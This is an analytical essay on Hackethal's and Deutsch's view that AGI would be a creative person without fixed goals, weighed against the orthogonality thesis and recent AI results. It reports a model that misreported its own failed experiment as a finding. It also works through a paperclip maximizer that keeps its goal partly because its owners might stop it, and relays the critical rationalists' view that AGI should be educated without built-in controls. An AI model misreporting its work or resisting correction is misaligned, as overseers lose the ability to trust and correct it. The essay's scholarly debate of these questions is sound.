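# Dennis Hackethal's argument that AGI will be a creative person, not a goal-optimizer

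## Who Dennis Hackethal is, and Deutsch's idea of a universal explainer

Dennis Hackethal is a software engineer in Silicon Valley who argues that a true artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a person. Most people use the term AGI for a computer system with abilities as broad as a human's, but Hackethal means a program that creates new explanations of the world, as people do when they work out why the seasons change or why a friend is angry. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing at solutions to problems and then criticizing the guesses, never by proving them or generalizing from data. This view is called critical rationalism. Hackethal also draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation. Deutsch added that anyone who can create explanations at all can in principle understand anything that can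 be understood. He calls such an entity a universal explainer.

Hackethal put most of this in writing in *A Window on Intelligence*, a book for general readers that he self-published in June 2020. It begins with the origin of computer programs and ends with space travel, and has chapters on universality, creativity and the "Ethics and Dangers of Intelligence Research". His podcast, *Artificial Creativity*, takes its name from a chapter of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His advice in the podcast's listing to anyone who wants AGI is to reject neuroscience and present AI research and "build a universal explainer instead". He has also been a guest on Christofer Lövgren's podcast, *Do Explain*. Episode 11, *A Window on Intelligence, with Dennis Hackethal*, covers the book, including how intelligence evolved. Hackethal's own answer is the "neo-Darwinian theory of the mind",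 which Ella Hoeppner (2021), in *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind*, sums up as ideas that copy themselves and compete inside a head. The title of episode 2, *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist*, presumably makes sense only to someone who already thinks an AGI would be a person, and that fearing it for its origins would therefore be prejudice.

### The argument in six steps

1. A brain is a physical object, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Some program could therefore do whatever a mind does.
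2. Minds create knowledge by guessing and criticizing, and there is no other way to create it.
3. Whoever can create explanations like this can in principle create any explanation. An AGI would have the same reach as a human being, no more and no less, and so would be a person.
4. Present AI is a different kind of thing. It follows a set method toward a set goal, and adding more of the same will not turn it into an AGI.
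5. A person's goals are ideas, which the person can criticize and replace like any others. An AGI would therefore have no fixed goal, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
6. An AGI would be dangerous in the way human beings are. People should raise and educate it and not try to build controls into its mind.

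Hackethal's book explicitly covers the points about computation and guesswork, and his podcast listing covers the universal explainer and the break with present AI research. The last two steps are a reconstruction from Deutsch and from *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a rebuttal by a critic who posts on Twitter as EpistemicHope. The critic began by paraphrasing the critical rationalists' view and reported that everyone seemed to accept the paraphrase. Hackethal would probably accept it too, since his notes to a podcast episode on the alleged dangers of AGI send listeners to Deutsch's essay and book.

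### Guessing and criticizing

An example from *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), slightly expanded here, shows what Popper had in mind. A prehistoric child watches a man cut a groove in a piece of wood. To copy him usefully, she has to know what the groove is for, which she can't tell from his hand movements alone. She guesses that he is making a bowl. Then he packs dry kindling into the groove, which makes little sense for a bowl, so she rejects that guess and makes another, that he wants a fire. She guessed the idea of fire-making rather than extracting it from what she saw, and used what she saw to rule out a worse idea. Popper called the guessing conjecture and the elimination of bad guesses refutation, or more broadly criticism.

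Deutsch adds that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising confidence in hypotheses as evidence comes in, could not have done this for her. It adjusts or chooses among existing guesses, and she needed a new one.

Popper argued against induction, the supposed method of getting theories by extending patterns from past experience. Hoeppner's *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019) quotes a long passage against it from Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch writes there that physicists accurately predicted the first atomic explosion in 1945, though no one had ever seen one, so they can't have extrapolated from earlier explosions. An inductivist could answer that they extrapolated from laws that had held in every experiment up to then. Deutsch calls this answer empty, because any proposed law, true or false, is a claim that the future will resemble the past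 in obeying it. The principle that the future will resemble the past therefore doesn't help anyone choose among laws. Many philosophers would still say that some form of induction survives this objection, perhaps as a rule for how far to trust a theory once somebody has thought of it. The critical rationalists' main point about AGI would still stand, since such a rule doesn't explain how new theories are created.

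Hackethal applies the same account to programming, his own trade. Hackethal writes that a programmer jumps to any solution at all, tries to improve it, invents others, and throws out the bad ones, and that "there is no other way." The program that survives is "hard to vary", Deutsch's phrase for a good explanation, because nearly every change would make it worse at solving its problem.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

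In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could run any program. Modern computers approximate it. Hackethal opens his book with this machine, and stresses that all universal Turing machines can perform the same computations and that a simulation is not a fake, because "the information processing is the same." Deutsch applies the idea to minds in his essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School reproduces. He argues that a program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything the laws of physics require a physical object to do, as finely as one likes, given enough time and memory. Brains are physical objects, so AGI must be possible, even though nobody knows how to write the program.

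*Why no AGI?* (2015), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, questioned the origins of this argument. Deutsch proved the universality of quantum computation in the 1980s, using a broader notion of computing than Turing's, so the post found it odd that he credits Turing with fully understanding the idea. This objection does little to weaken the argument, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, though far more slowly. Even a brain that exploited quantum effects would therefore differ from an ordinary computer only in speed and memory.

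A harder problem is that a cheap phone is also a universal computer, and it understands nothing. The technology writer Venkatesh Rao makes roughly this objection in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, where he says the generality of a Turing machine doesn't imply the generality of intelligence. He is right about the argument from hardware alone, but Deutsch has a separate argument about software, which he gave in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*.

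There Deutsch takes up the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that extraterrestrials may comprehend things we never could, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics. If their advantage were speed or memory, we could add those. If it were a special organ of thought, Deutsch says, that organ would have to be a computer exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it. He imagines a person whose brain lacks whatever part love requires, and who could love once fitted with such a device.

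This argument may not fully establish Deutsch's claim. A follower of Rees could say that Deutsch has conceded the point, because the person needed a new part to have the new thought. Deutsch could answer that a human without the device could run its program step by step with pencil and paper. Yet he also says, in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), that a chess computer that beats the world champion "doesn't know what it's done", because all it did was follow rules. If following a program's rules is not understanding, then a human's ability to follow any program does not show that humans can understand everything.

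The remaining claim is that explanation has no known upper limit. Patel asked what could falsify it, and Deutsch said that no experiment could, since it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by asking anyone who calls a problem forever insoluble to explain why, and he thinks every such explanation so far has been bad. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, but Deutsch says a physicist who found an undecidable function in the laws of nature could still write it down and study its properties, and would lose only the ability to calculate some predictions. This is a decent reason not to believe in any particular limit, but it doesn't show that there is none.

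### All or nothing

Followers of Deutsch also deny that there are halfway cases. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* says that dogs are not universal knowledge creators and that "there is no such thing as a partially universal knowledge creator." The quoted claim is trivially true given the meaning of "universal", but it doesn't settle the more important question of whether something could create a few explanations and be unable to create the rest.

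Deutsch models the sharp line on numeral systems in a chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* called "The Jump to Universality", which Hackethal recommends to listeners. Roman numerals run out of symbols as numbers grow. Ten digits can represent numbers of any size if a digit's value depends on its place, so a small change to the system removed the limit on what it could represent. But Roman numerals can still represent a great many numbers, and by analogy there could be minds that can create a great many explanations but not all of them.

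Patel suggested that a cat might be making a conjecture and testing it when it climbs onto a counter, leaps at a door handle and opens the door, without ever having seen it done. Deutsch disagrees. He argues that a wolf running through a forest can cope with a pattern of trees no wolf has met before because its genes carry an extremely sophisticated program for turning what it sees into what it does. Another wolf in the same spot would do the same. Neither wolf can tell a story about the chase, which Deutsch considers the same sort of act as explaining something. His reply shows that the cat could open the door without creativity, but leaves open whether some other creature might have a little.

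*The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense* argues that nothing could count against the category of universal explainer, because if a machine produced what looked like far-reaching explanations, Deutsch could always call them mimicry. Brett Hall, who popularizes Deutsch's ideas, answered that falsifiability is a standard for science and shouldn't be demanded of philosophy. That is a fair point about philosophy in general, but it is less convincing here because the critical rationalists use the category to predict which machines will and won't succeed.

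### Why an AGI would be a person

Deutsch argues that if every thinking entity must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, then understanding any of them requires the concepts we already use for human beings, such as culture, creativity, disobedience and morality. He calls such entities "people" because that is the ordinary word for beings of that sort, whatever their brains are made of. His claim is partly moral as well as descriptive, and he moves from a shared ability to shared rights without much argument.

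Deutsch uses the same reasoning to distinguish sharply between AI and AGI. He thinks a program can't get closer to AGI by doing more things well, though it can on the popular usage of the term. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* traces that usage to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who in 2007 contrasted AGI with "narrow" systems that show intelligence only in their own domains. Deutsch says chess programs have improved since Turing's first design of 1948 because programmers found better ways to confine the search to moves likely to win. An AGI could learn chess too, but it could also decline to play, choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent another game. He calls every program to date a TOM, a "Totally Obedient Moron", and an AGI a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

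In the 2022 interview, Deutsch said that a human champion can write a book about how he or she won, and that the program that beats the champion cannot. This illustration has aged badly, because language models now readily write such accounts. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that these models already have general intelligence, based on the same behavioral evidence we accept from one another. Deutsch would have to say that the models' accounts are not explanations in his sense, and to justify that he would need a theory of creativity in addition to the idea of universality.

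### Speed and memory

If humans and AGIs are both universal explainers, then hardware can make them differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch guesses that one could even install a human mind in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. The ape has far less memory, but he reasons that people use only a little of theirs at any one time. He adds that it would be highly immoral to try. More memory or a faster processor would let an AGI reach an explanation sooner, but a human could still understand it.

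EpistemicHope accepts the principle but doubts that it matters much. People can multiply, but they use an enormously complicated general-purpose mind to do it, which takes many orders of magnitude more computation than the multiplication function in Python, a common programming language. Two machines that can do the same things can therefore differ that much in efficiency. An AGI could also think exactly as a person does, but a thousand times faster, and so do a year of thinking in about nine hours. A human could understand any of its ideas, but by the time they had understood one, the AGI would have had many more.

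Deutsch calls this worry a fallacy because the technology that speeds up AGIs will also speed up human thought. People have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. This is the best reply available, and it would work if the two kinds of speed-up arrived together. Patel said in the interview that he did not accept that human brains are so easy to expand, and it is hard to see why they would be. Better chips speed up a program, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a brain, and a notebook or a search engine does not make neurons fire faster. Deutsch's argument shows that the gap could close, but how long it stays open depends on engineering.

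Patel also pointed to differences among humans. In one national survey, between 21 and 24 percent of American adults could not do things like find the expiry date on a driver's license, and Patel asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that so many people cannot have defective brains, so the cause must be software, meaning ideas, interests and culture. Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin and never will, though nothing about Hall's brain prevents it. Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores still correlate at about 0.8, which looks more like an effect of hardware. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that some unknown feature of the twins might lead adults to treat them alike. That is possible, but he had no candidate for the feature, and a critical rationalist should want one.

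Deutsch thinks our ancestors were universal explainers for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. So if we know only that something is a universal explainer, we can infer very little about what it will achieve, or how quickly. Most of the critical rationalists EpistemicHope talked to seem to have accepted this. They thought AGIs might be far more productive than people, and that AGIs with a motive to wipe out humanity could do it.

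## What creativity requires, and whether present AI has it

Popper described a creative mind as one that guesses and criticizes, but a programmer who wants to build an AGI also needs to know how a mind does this. Hackethal's proposal is the neo-Darwinian theory of the mind, which he set out in his book, on Lövgren's podcast and in an essay for *Conjecture Magazine*. Hoeppner, a software engineer and independent AGI researcher, summarized the theory in January 2021 in order to criticize it.

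### Ideas that copy themselves

Hackethal borrows the mechanism from biology. A gene that is copied more often than its rivals becomes common in a population. Copying errors create new variants, some of which spread even more successfully, and over many generations this produces eyes and wings without a designer. Biologists call anything that spreads this way a replicator.

In Hackethal's theory, the ideas in a single mind are replicators too. As Hoeppner describes it, each idea makes copies of itself, and occasionally a copy is slightly different. The ideas compete for a place in the mind, and the ones that copy themselves best become the most common. This competition is supposed to explain creativity, just as competition among genes explains why living things are well adapted.

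In an invented example, a gardener's tomato plant has wilted, and her mind holds three ideas about the cause: the plant needs water, it has had too much sun, or a neighbor has cursed it. Her mind has room for twelve copies in total and starts with four of each idea. In every round, each copy of the water idea becomes three, each copy of the sun idea becomes two, and each copy of the curse idea remains one. Crowding then shrinks all three groups in proportion until the total is twelve again. The counts are six, four and two after one round, about eight, three and one after two, and about nine, three and zero after three.

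Then one copy of the thirst idea is miscopied as "the plant can't take up water". Perhaps this variant spreads faster than the original because the gardener has noticed that the soil is wet. It takes over in turn, and she now suspects that the roots are rotting, though nobody told her this and she did not observe it in the plant.

Hackethal also uses the theory to explain how people became creative. In his account, some pre-human ancestor had ideas that stayed much the same throughout its life, until a genetic mutation allowed one or more of them to start copying themselves. Ideas then began to compete, and general intelligence eventually followed. This would give Deutsch's followers a mechanism for the sharp line they draw between people and animals, since a mind's ideas either copy themselves or they don't. But if general intelligence came later, some creatures must have had competing ideas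 without yet being generally intelligent, and they look a lot like the halfway cases that Deutsch's followers deny.

### Hoeppner's objections

The dispute is friendly. Hackethal invited Hoeppner onto his podcast to present her theory of AGI, and introduced her as one of maybe a handful of people in the world whose approach nobody has refuted.

Hoeppner's simplest objection is that copying wastes memory. Instead of storing the same idea nine times, a computer could store it once with a number, which she calls its weight, and raise the weight whenever the idea would have copied itself. The gardener's mind would then hold three entries, and their weights would go from 4, 4 and 4 to 9, 3 and 0 by the same arithmetic as before.

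Hoeppner had already put this to Hackethal, and she quotes the reply from his essay. He says she follows Donald Campbell, who applied evolutionary thinking to knowledge. On this view, evolution needs only variation and selective retention, meaning that things vary and some of the variants last. Hackethal says he is "agnostic on the question of necessity", but he thinks replication in a mind helps explain "a great many things" that would otherwise be harder or impossible to explain. Hoeppner answers that her version behaves exactly as his does, so it must explain just as much, and that it uses less memory.

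She is right if a single number captures everything that matters about an idea's copies, but it might not. If some copies of the thirst idea were stored with the gardener's memories of droughts and others with her worries about the water bill, they would face different rivals and might change in different ways. A single total would lose that information. In the passage Hoeppner quotes, Hackethal doesn't make this argument or name any of the many things. Without an example, it is hard to see what the copies add.

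Hoeppner also objects to the evolutionary story. She argues that a brain that had never held self-copying ideas would probably have no spare memory for them, so the first ones would crowd out ideas the animal needed to stay alive. She compares this to a form of brain cancer. Natural selection would then remove the mutation long before it led to intelligence. Whether this would happen depends on how fast the first ideas copied themselves and how full the brain was. Many genomes contain stretches of DNA that copy themselves from place to place without helping the organism, and the organisms mostly survive, so self-copying need not be fatal. Hackethal would still have to explain why the damage stayed small long enough for intelligence to evolve.

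The most serious objection is about criticism. Copying errors can serve as conjecture because they produce new ideas. But criticism, in Popper's sense, means finding a contradiction between ideas and trying to resolve it. Hoeppner sees no reason why ideas that compete to copy themselves would lead a mind to look for contradictions, though she allows that such behavior could somehow emerge. Her own version with weights doesn't explain it either, so she rejects that version as an account of general intelligence.

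The tomato plant example illustrates her point. The better idea won because the example gave it the highest copying rate. If the curse had that rate instead, because it is frightening and hard to stop thinking about, the gardener would end up with nine copies of the curse. The theory needs a mechanism that makes wet soil count against the idea that the plant is thirsty. A defender could suggest that some ideas evolve to attack whatever contradicts them, since eliminating a rival frees up room. But an idea would gain just as much room by eliminating a rival that was consistent with it, so competition for space doesn't favor detecting contradictions.

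### The proofs of October 2026

Hackethal and Deutsch's claim that nobody has explained creativity is easier to defend than their claim that present AI doesn't have it. The second claim was easier to believe in June 2020, when Hackethal published his book.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced three discoveries by its models, in mathematics, computer science and physics, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The mathematical one is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply at certain moments. The conjecture is, roughly, that this focusing can't last, so a wave is much less concentrated on average over a stretch of time than at its most concentrated moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in every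 dimension on October 18, and the next day it had a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

The model's method matters more here than the problem's fame. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), the model introduced a new auxiliary equation, which is an equation that isn't part of the original question but helps answer it. There is no known procedure for finding the right auxiliary equation for Sogge's conjecture. Someone has to propose a candidate and test it, which is very close to what Popper meant by conjecture and criticism.

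The proof was not a lucky exception. Earlier in October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Most of the results were general proofs. Only 78, or 21 percent, were counterexamples, which a computer can search for very fast without much insight.

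A better argument for the skeptic is that the models recombine what people already know. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a May 2026 result in which an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model used familiar tools in an area where apparently nobody had used them before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said it "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

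Bubeck's remark fairly describes the May result, but it would also describe much good human mathematics. The remark fits the October proof less well, because that proof contains a new equation. A program that only rearranged accepted opinion would also have trouble contradicting it. Quanta Magazine reports another case, in which an AI discovered a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong.

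### Is a proof an explanation?

Deutsch could accept all of this and still deny that the models have created any explanations. A proof can establish that something is true without making clear why, which an explanation must do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and many mathematicians complained that they still didn't know why four were enough. Deutsch's own criterion for a good explanation, that it is hard to vary, doesn't distinguish explanations from proofs. Changing one line of a proof usually ruins it, but changing one digit also ruins a long multiplication, and nobody would call that an explanation.

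Several mathematicians' reactions to the new proofs support this distinction. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a specialist describes reading an AI proof in the specialist's own field. The proof covers routine preparations at length, then introduces the crucial step, a particular way of aligning quantum states, deep inside the paper and "without any fuss or fanfare". A Lean version exists, the specialist writes, "but that doesn't give me any understanding." A mathematician similarly told Quanta Magazine, about the object that was supposed to be impossible, that the formal check makes people confident in the result but the work of digesting the proof has only begun. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

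These reactions show that the models' work is poorly explained, not that it lacks new ideas. The specialist did find a new idea in the proof, and was annoyed that it was buried. Human mathematicians also publish proofs that take their colleagues years to absorb, and nobody concludes that those mathematicians aren't creative.

Results in biology come closer to explanation in the everyday sense. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of AI agents that analyzed existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents compared the effects of disrupting genes against the scientific literature and proposed biological mechanisms that might explain what they found. A mechanism is how one thing causes another, so these proposals are at least attempts at explanation. They are still guesses that the scientists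 have yet to test, and a skeptic could say that the agents took most of the material from the literature.

If the results alone can't settle whether the models are creative, the critical rationalists can appeal to how the models produced them. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish between judging creativity by the observable qualities of what someone makes and judging it by the processes behind it, including their personal and social side. They argue that agents built on language models are creative in the first sense. Deutsch and Hackethal could agree and say that their argument was always about the process.

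This reply saves the claim but makes it very hard to support. Showing that a language model lacks the creative process requires knowing what that process is, and Deutsch says that nobody knows how to write the program. Hackethal tries to describe the process, but his theory doesn't explain how criticism arises. A critical rationalist might answer that people are unlikely to build a creative program by accident, before they understand creativity. That is reasonable, but it is hard for Hackethal to insist on it, because he thinks creativity began with a chance mutation that nobody understood.

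### Where the models fall short

The best evidence for Hackethal's side comes from ordinary research work, where models do much worse than in mathematics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. None met the standard, not even the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities.

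*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round of the same project, found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. They could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful person would have criticized that conjecture, in Popper's sense, by asking whether the setup was at fault.

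Epoch AI also tested invention directly by asking models to discover a new technique for training AI (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with a human-made method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human-made method's improvement. That is a poor result, but the comparison is with a single successful invention. Most human researchers would probably also fall short if asked to match a particular good paper they had not read.

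Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, offered two readings of the early October results. They could be a real step toward AGI, or they could come from a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers, in which case they might not carry over to anything else. He complained that OpenAI had revealed too little to decide between them. The second reading could explain why the models are so much better at mathematics than at Epoch AI's tasks. In mathematics, the models would supply the guesses and the checking software would supply much of the criticism. Epoch AI's tasks come with no such software, so a model has to find its own mistakes. The local smoothing proof doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since the model wrote it in ordinary mathematical language a day before the Lean version existed, though Lean may still have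 helped to train the model.

OpenAI's October proof is awkward for anyone who thinks creativity is all or nothing, whether or not it counts as creating an explanation. If it counts, then some programs can create some explanations but are poor at creating others, and Deutsch's followers have to accept a halfway case or argue that the programs are already people. If it doesn't count because it is only a proof, then neither does the celebrated 2025 proof by Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. OpenAI's result implies the same conjecture in all dimensions.

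The critical rationalists could ask AI for something harder than a proof, such as a new concept. One could remove every trace of negative numbers from a model's training text and see whether the model ever invented them. Success would be difficult to dismiss as recombination, but failure would be harder to interpret, because most people would presumably fail too, and Deutsch counts all people as universal explainers.

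## Why a creative mind is said to have no fixed goal

If someone eventually writes a creative program, Deutsch's followers expect it to choose its own goals and revise them as it learns, as people do. Many researchers who worry about AI, relying on the orthogonality thesis, think it could instead be brilliant at everything and still pursue only one goal, perhaps a trivial one.

### The orthogonality thesis

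In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as two axes along which artificial minds can vary freely. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means, as most people want money. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a long defense of Bostrom's thesis, allows a few exceptions. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would severely impair any mind that had it.

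The weak form of the thesis is only that such minds are possible. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, this means the possible designs include both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. The strong form adds that a mind with a strange goal is no harder to build than one with a sensible goal, apart from any difficulty in the goal itself. Someone could accept the weak form and reject the strong one, perhaps because they think a mind that learns from people will tend to pick up human goals.

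The critical rationalists have to reject even the weak form, at least for creative minds. If a creative mind with a permanent silly goal is possible, even if unlikely, then an AGI could be creative and still have such a goal.

### Why a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal

The usual example of a goal-optimizer is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* uses it to illustrate how an AGI could destroy humanity even if its designers were competent and meant no harm.

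Researchers usually describe such an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Since the agent can't be sure what its actions will lead to, it multiplies the number for each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. The sum, EU(a), is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

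A paperclip maximizer that runs a factory might consider rewriting its own program so that it wants to protect forests instead. Its utility is the number of paperclips made, in millions. If it keeps its goal, there is a 90 percent chance that it will make 1,000 million paperclips and a 10 percent chance that its owners will stop it at 100 million. The expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100, or 910. If it rewrites its goal, it will close the factory and plant trees, though there is a 20 percent chance that its owners will make it fill one last order of 50 million. The expected utility is 0.2 × 50, or 10, so it keeps its goal.

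The maximizer can fully understand the case for forests and even predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards. But trees don't count toward its utility, and it has no other standard for deciding.

The same reasoning would make the maximizer change its goal in one case. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps the maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain. Even if the maximizer sees only a one-in-a-million chance that the kidnapper will keep its word, obeying yields an expected 100 billion paperclips and refusing yields almost none. The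 maximizer therefore gives up its goal because it expects that doing so will lead to more paperclips.

### The argument from criticism

The critical rationalists think a creative mind has no fixed goal, because its goals are as open to criticism as its other ideas. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* paraphrases their view with the example that people are born with a fear of heights, yet some learn to find skydiving exhilarating. On this view, an AGI would also start with some inclinations, left over from its design, and could overcome them. It would still want things. *AI Doom*, an essay that borrows Deutsch's notion of creativity, says a true AGI would necessarily have "its own desires, whims, and goals".

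Some of the premises are in Hackethal's book, though applying them to an AGI's final goals is a reconstruction. Hackethal defines a problem as a conflict between ideas, and says a conflict shows that at least one of the ideas is false. Some of his examples involve desires, such as the inventor Charles Babbage's desire to save sailors who were dying because of errors in their navigation tables. If a desire can be one side of a conflict, and either side can be mistaken, then presumably a desire can be mistaken. But Babbage tried to resolve the conflict by fixing the tables, without giving up his desire to save lives. A paperclip maximizer could likewise resolve the conflict between wanting paperclips and not having enough of them by making more.

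A designer might try to put the paperclip goal beyond the reach of criticism. The critical rationalists say this would either break the mind's general creativity or produce a "slave-monstrosity", in the paraphrase's words, with its values frozen in. The paraphrase contains no explanation of why creativity would suffer, but a critical rationalist could argue that nobody knows in advance which ideas a discovery will overturn. A maximizer trying to find out why its customers have stopped ordering might have to ask what paperclips are for, which could easily lead it to ask whether they are worth making. Preventing it from asking the second question might also prevent it from asking the first.

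If the maximizer can't criticize its goal, it isn't fully creative, and creative people can outwit it. If it can criticize its goal, it can also drop it, much as Deutsch's AGI could decline to play chess. The claim that people can outwit an uncreative maximizer needs some defense, because chess programs beat every human being and Deutsch says they have no creativity at all. A critical rationalist can answer that people can't change the rules of chess mid-game, but they can do something unexpected in a war or a market.

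The "slave-monstrosity", a mind with frozen values that is still creative about everything else, is a bigger difficulty. Such a mind would be exactly the kind that the orthogonality thesis allows. To rule it out, critical rationalists have to show that protecting one idea damages the rest of the mind's thinking, not just that the result would be monstrous. Ordinary people seem to be evidence against that. Most parents couldn't argue themselves out of loving their children, and this doesn't make them worse at thinking about other things, such as physics.

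A goal can also be protected without blocking any thoughts. The factory maximizer could consider every argument against paperclips, including that they are worthless. It kept its goal because none of those arguments changed what it counted as success.

### Criticizing a goal takes another goal

EpistemicHope, the critic who wrote the paraphrase, agrees that an AGI's goals would be ideas and would change over time, but disagrees with Hackethal about how a mind criticizes a goal. A student who plans to become a doctor might ask whether he would be happier as a programmer, or whether he could save more lives by working in finance and giving money away. He might realize that he only wants to please his parents. Each of these criticisms appeals to something else he cares about. If someone told him to paint things orange instead because the world would then have more orange things, he would agree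 that it would but ignore the advice, because he doesn't care how many orange things there are.

He can also question the goals he used as standards, such as making money, but only by judging them against further goals. Eventually he reaches goals that he holds for no further reason, or a set of goals that support one another in a circle. The paperclip maximizer reaches that point immediately because it has only one final goal. It can keep inventing alternative goals, as a creative mind would, but it will judge each one by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips.

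EpistemicHope also has informal evidence that people protect their goals. Workshop participants discussed whether they would rather press a button making everyone asexual or one making everyone bisexual. EpistemicHope had the impression that asexual people would refuse a pill to strengthen their sex drive, and that people with a strong sex drive would refuse a pill to remove it. The question on the worksheet was about changing everyone, which is different from changing oneself, but the pattern is plausible. Nobody had to make either preference permanent, because the people who have it want to keep it.

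Hackethal's own rule for holding ideas makes this harder for him to dismiss. In a discussion of animal suffering on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he holds his views because he is "not aware of any criticisms I haven't addressed", and that he has no rational reason to drop them until there are some. He also said he doesn't use credences (numerical degrees of belief), so he would probably object to the probabilities in the expected utility formula. But the maximizer could follow his rule instead of using probabilities. It could hold its goal tentatively, invite criticism, and answer every critic that the proposed change would mean fewer paperclips. Hackethal would need a criticism that this reply doesn't answer.

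Hackethal's book suggests an argument against fixed goals. He prefers programs that are hard to vary because choosing one of countless variants "without any functional advantage is irrational". By the same standard, a paperclip maximizer would need a reason to want paperclips rather than staples. But a functional advantage is an advantage for some purpose, and if the purpose is to make paperclips, wanting staples would be a disadvantage. The two goals look interchangeable only to someone who cares about neither. Similarly, a mother could easily have had a different child to love, but it isn't irrational of her to prefer her own.

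A critical rationalist could instead argue that the maximizer might be wrong about what its goal is. As it learns more, it will meet cases its designers never considered, such as a paperclip too small to hold paper, and will have to guess whether they count. A long series of these guesses could take it far from its original goal. This seems to me the most promising argument that a creative mind's goals would drift, but it doesn't show that they would drift toward anything better.

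### Reflecting without revising

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reached a conclusion similar to the critical rationalists' with a different argument. They argued in 2021 that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, meaning at least human-level ability at everything relevant. The claim that any intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has. General intelligence includes skill at ethics, so a superintelligent AI should be able to work out that it is wrong to kill everyone to make paperclips.

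Müller and Cannon asked what could prevent this, and Häggström answers each of the four possibilities they listed:

| Possibility | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The agent can't reflect on its goals. | No. A superintelligent agent can do this by definition. |
| It can, but it doesn't. | Unclear. It may depend on the design. |
| It reflects, but never revises its goals. | Mostly true, apart from special cases like the kidnapping. |
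| It revises its goals, but doesn't act on the new ones. | No. An agent's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. |

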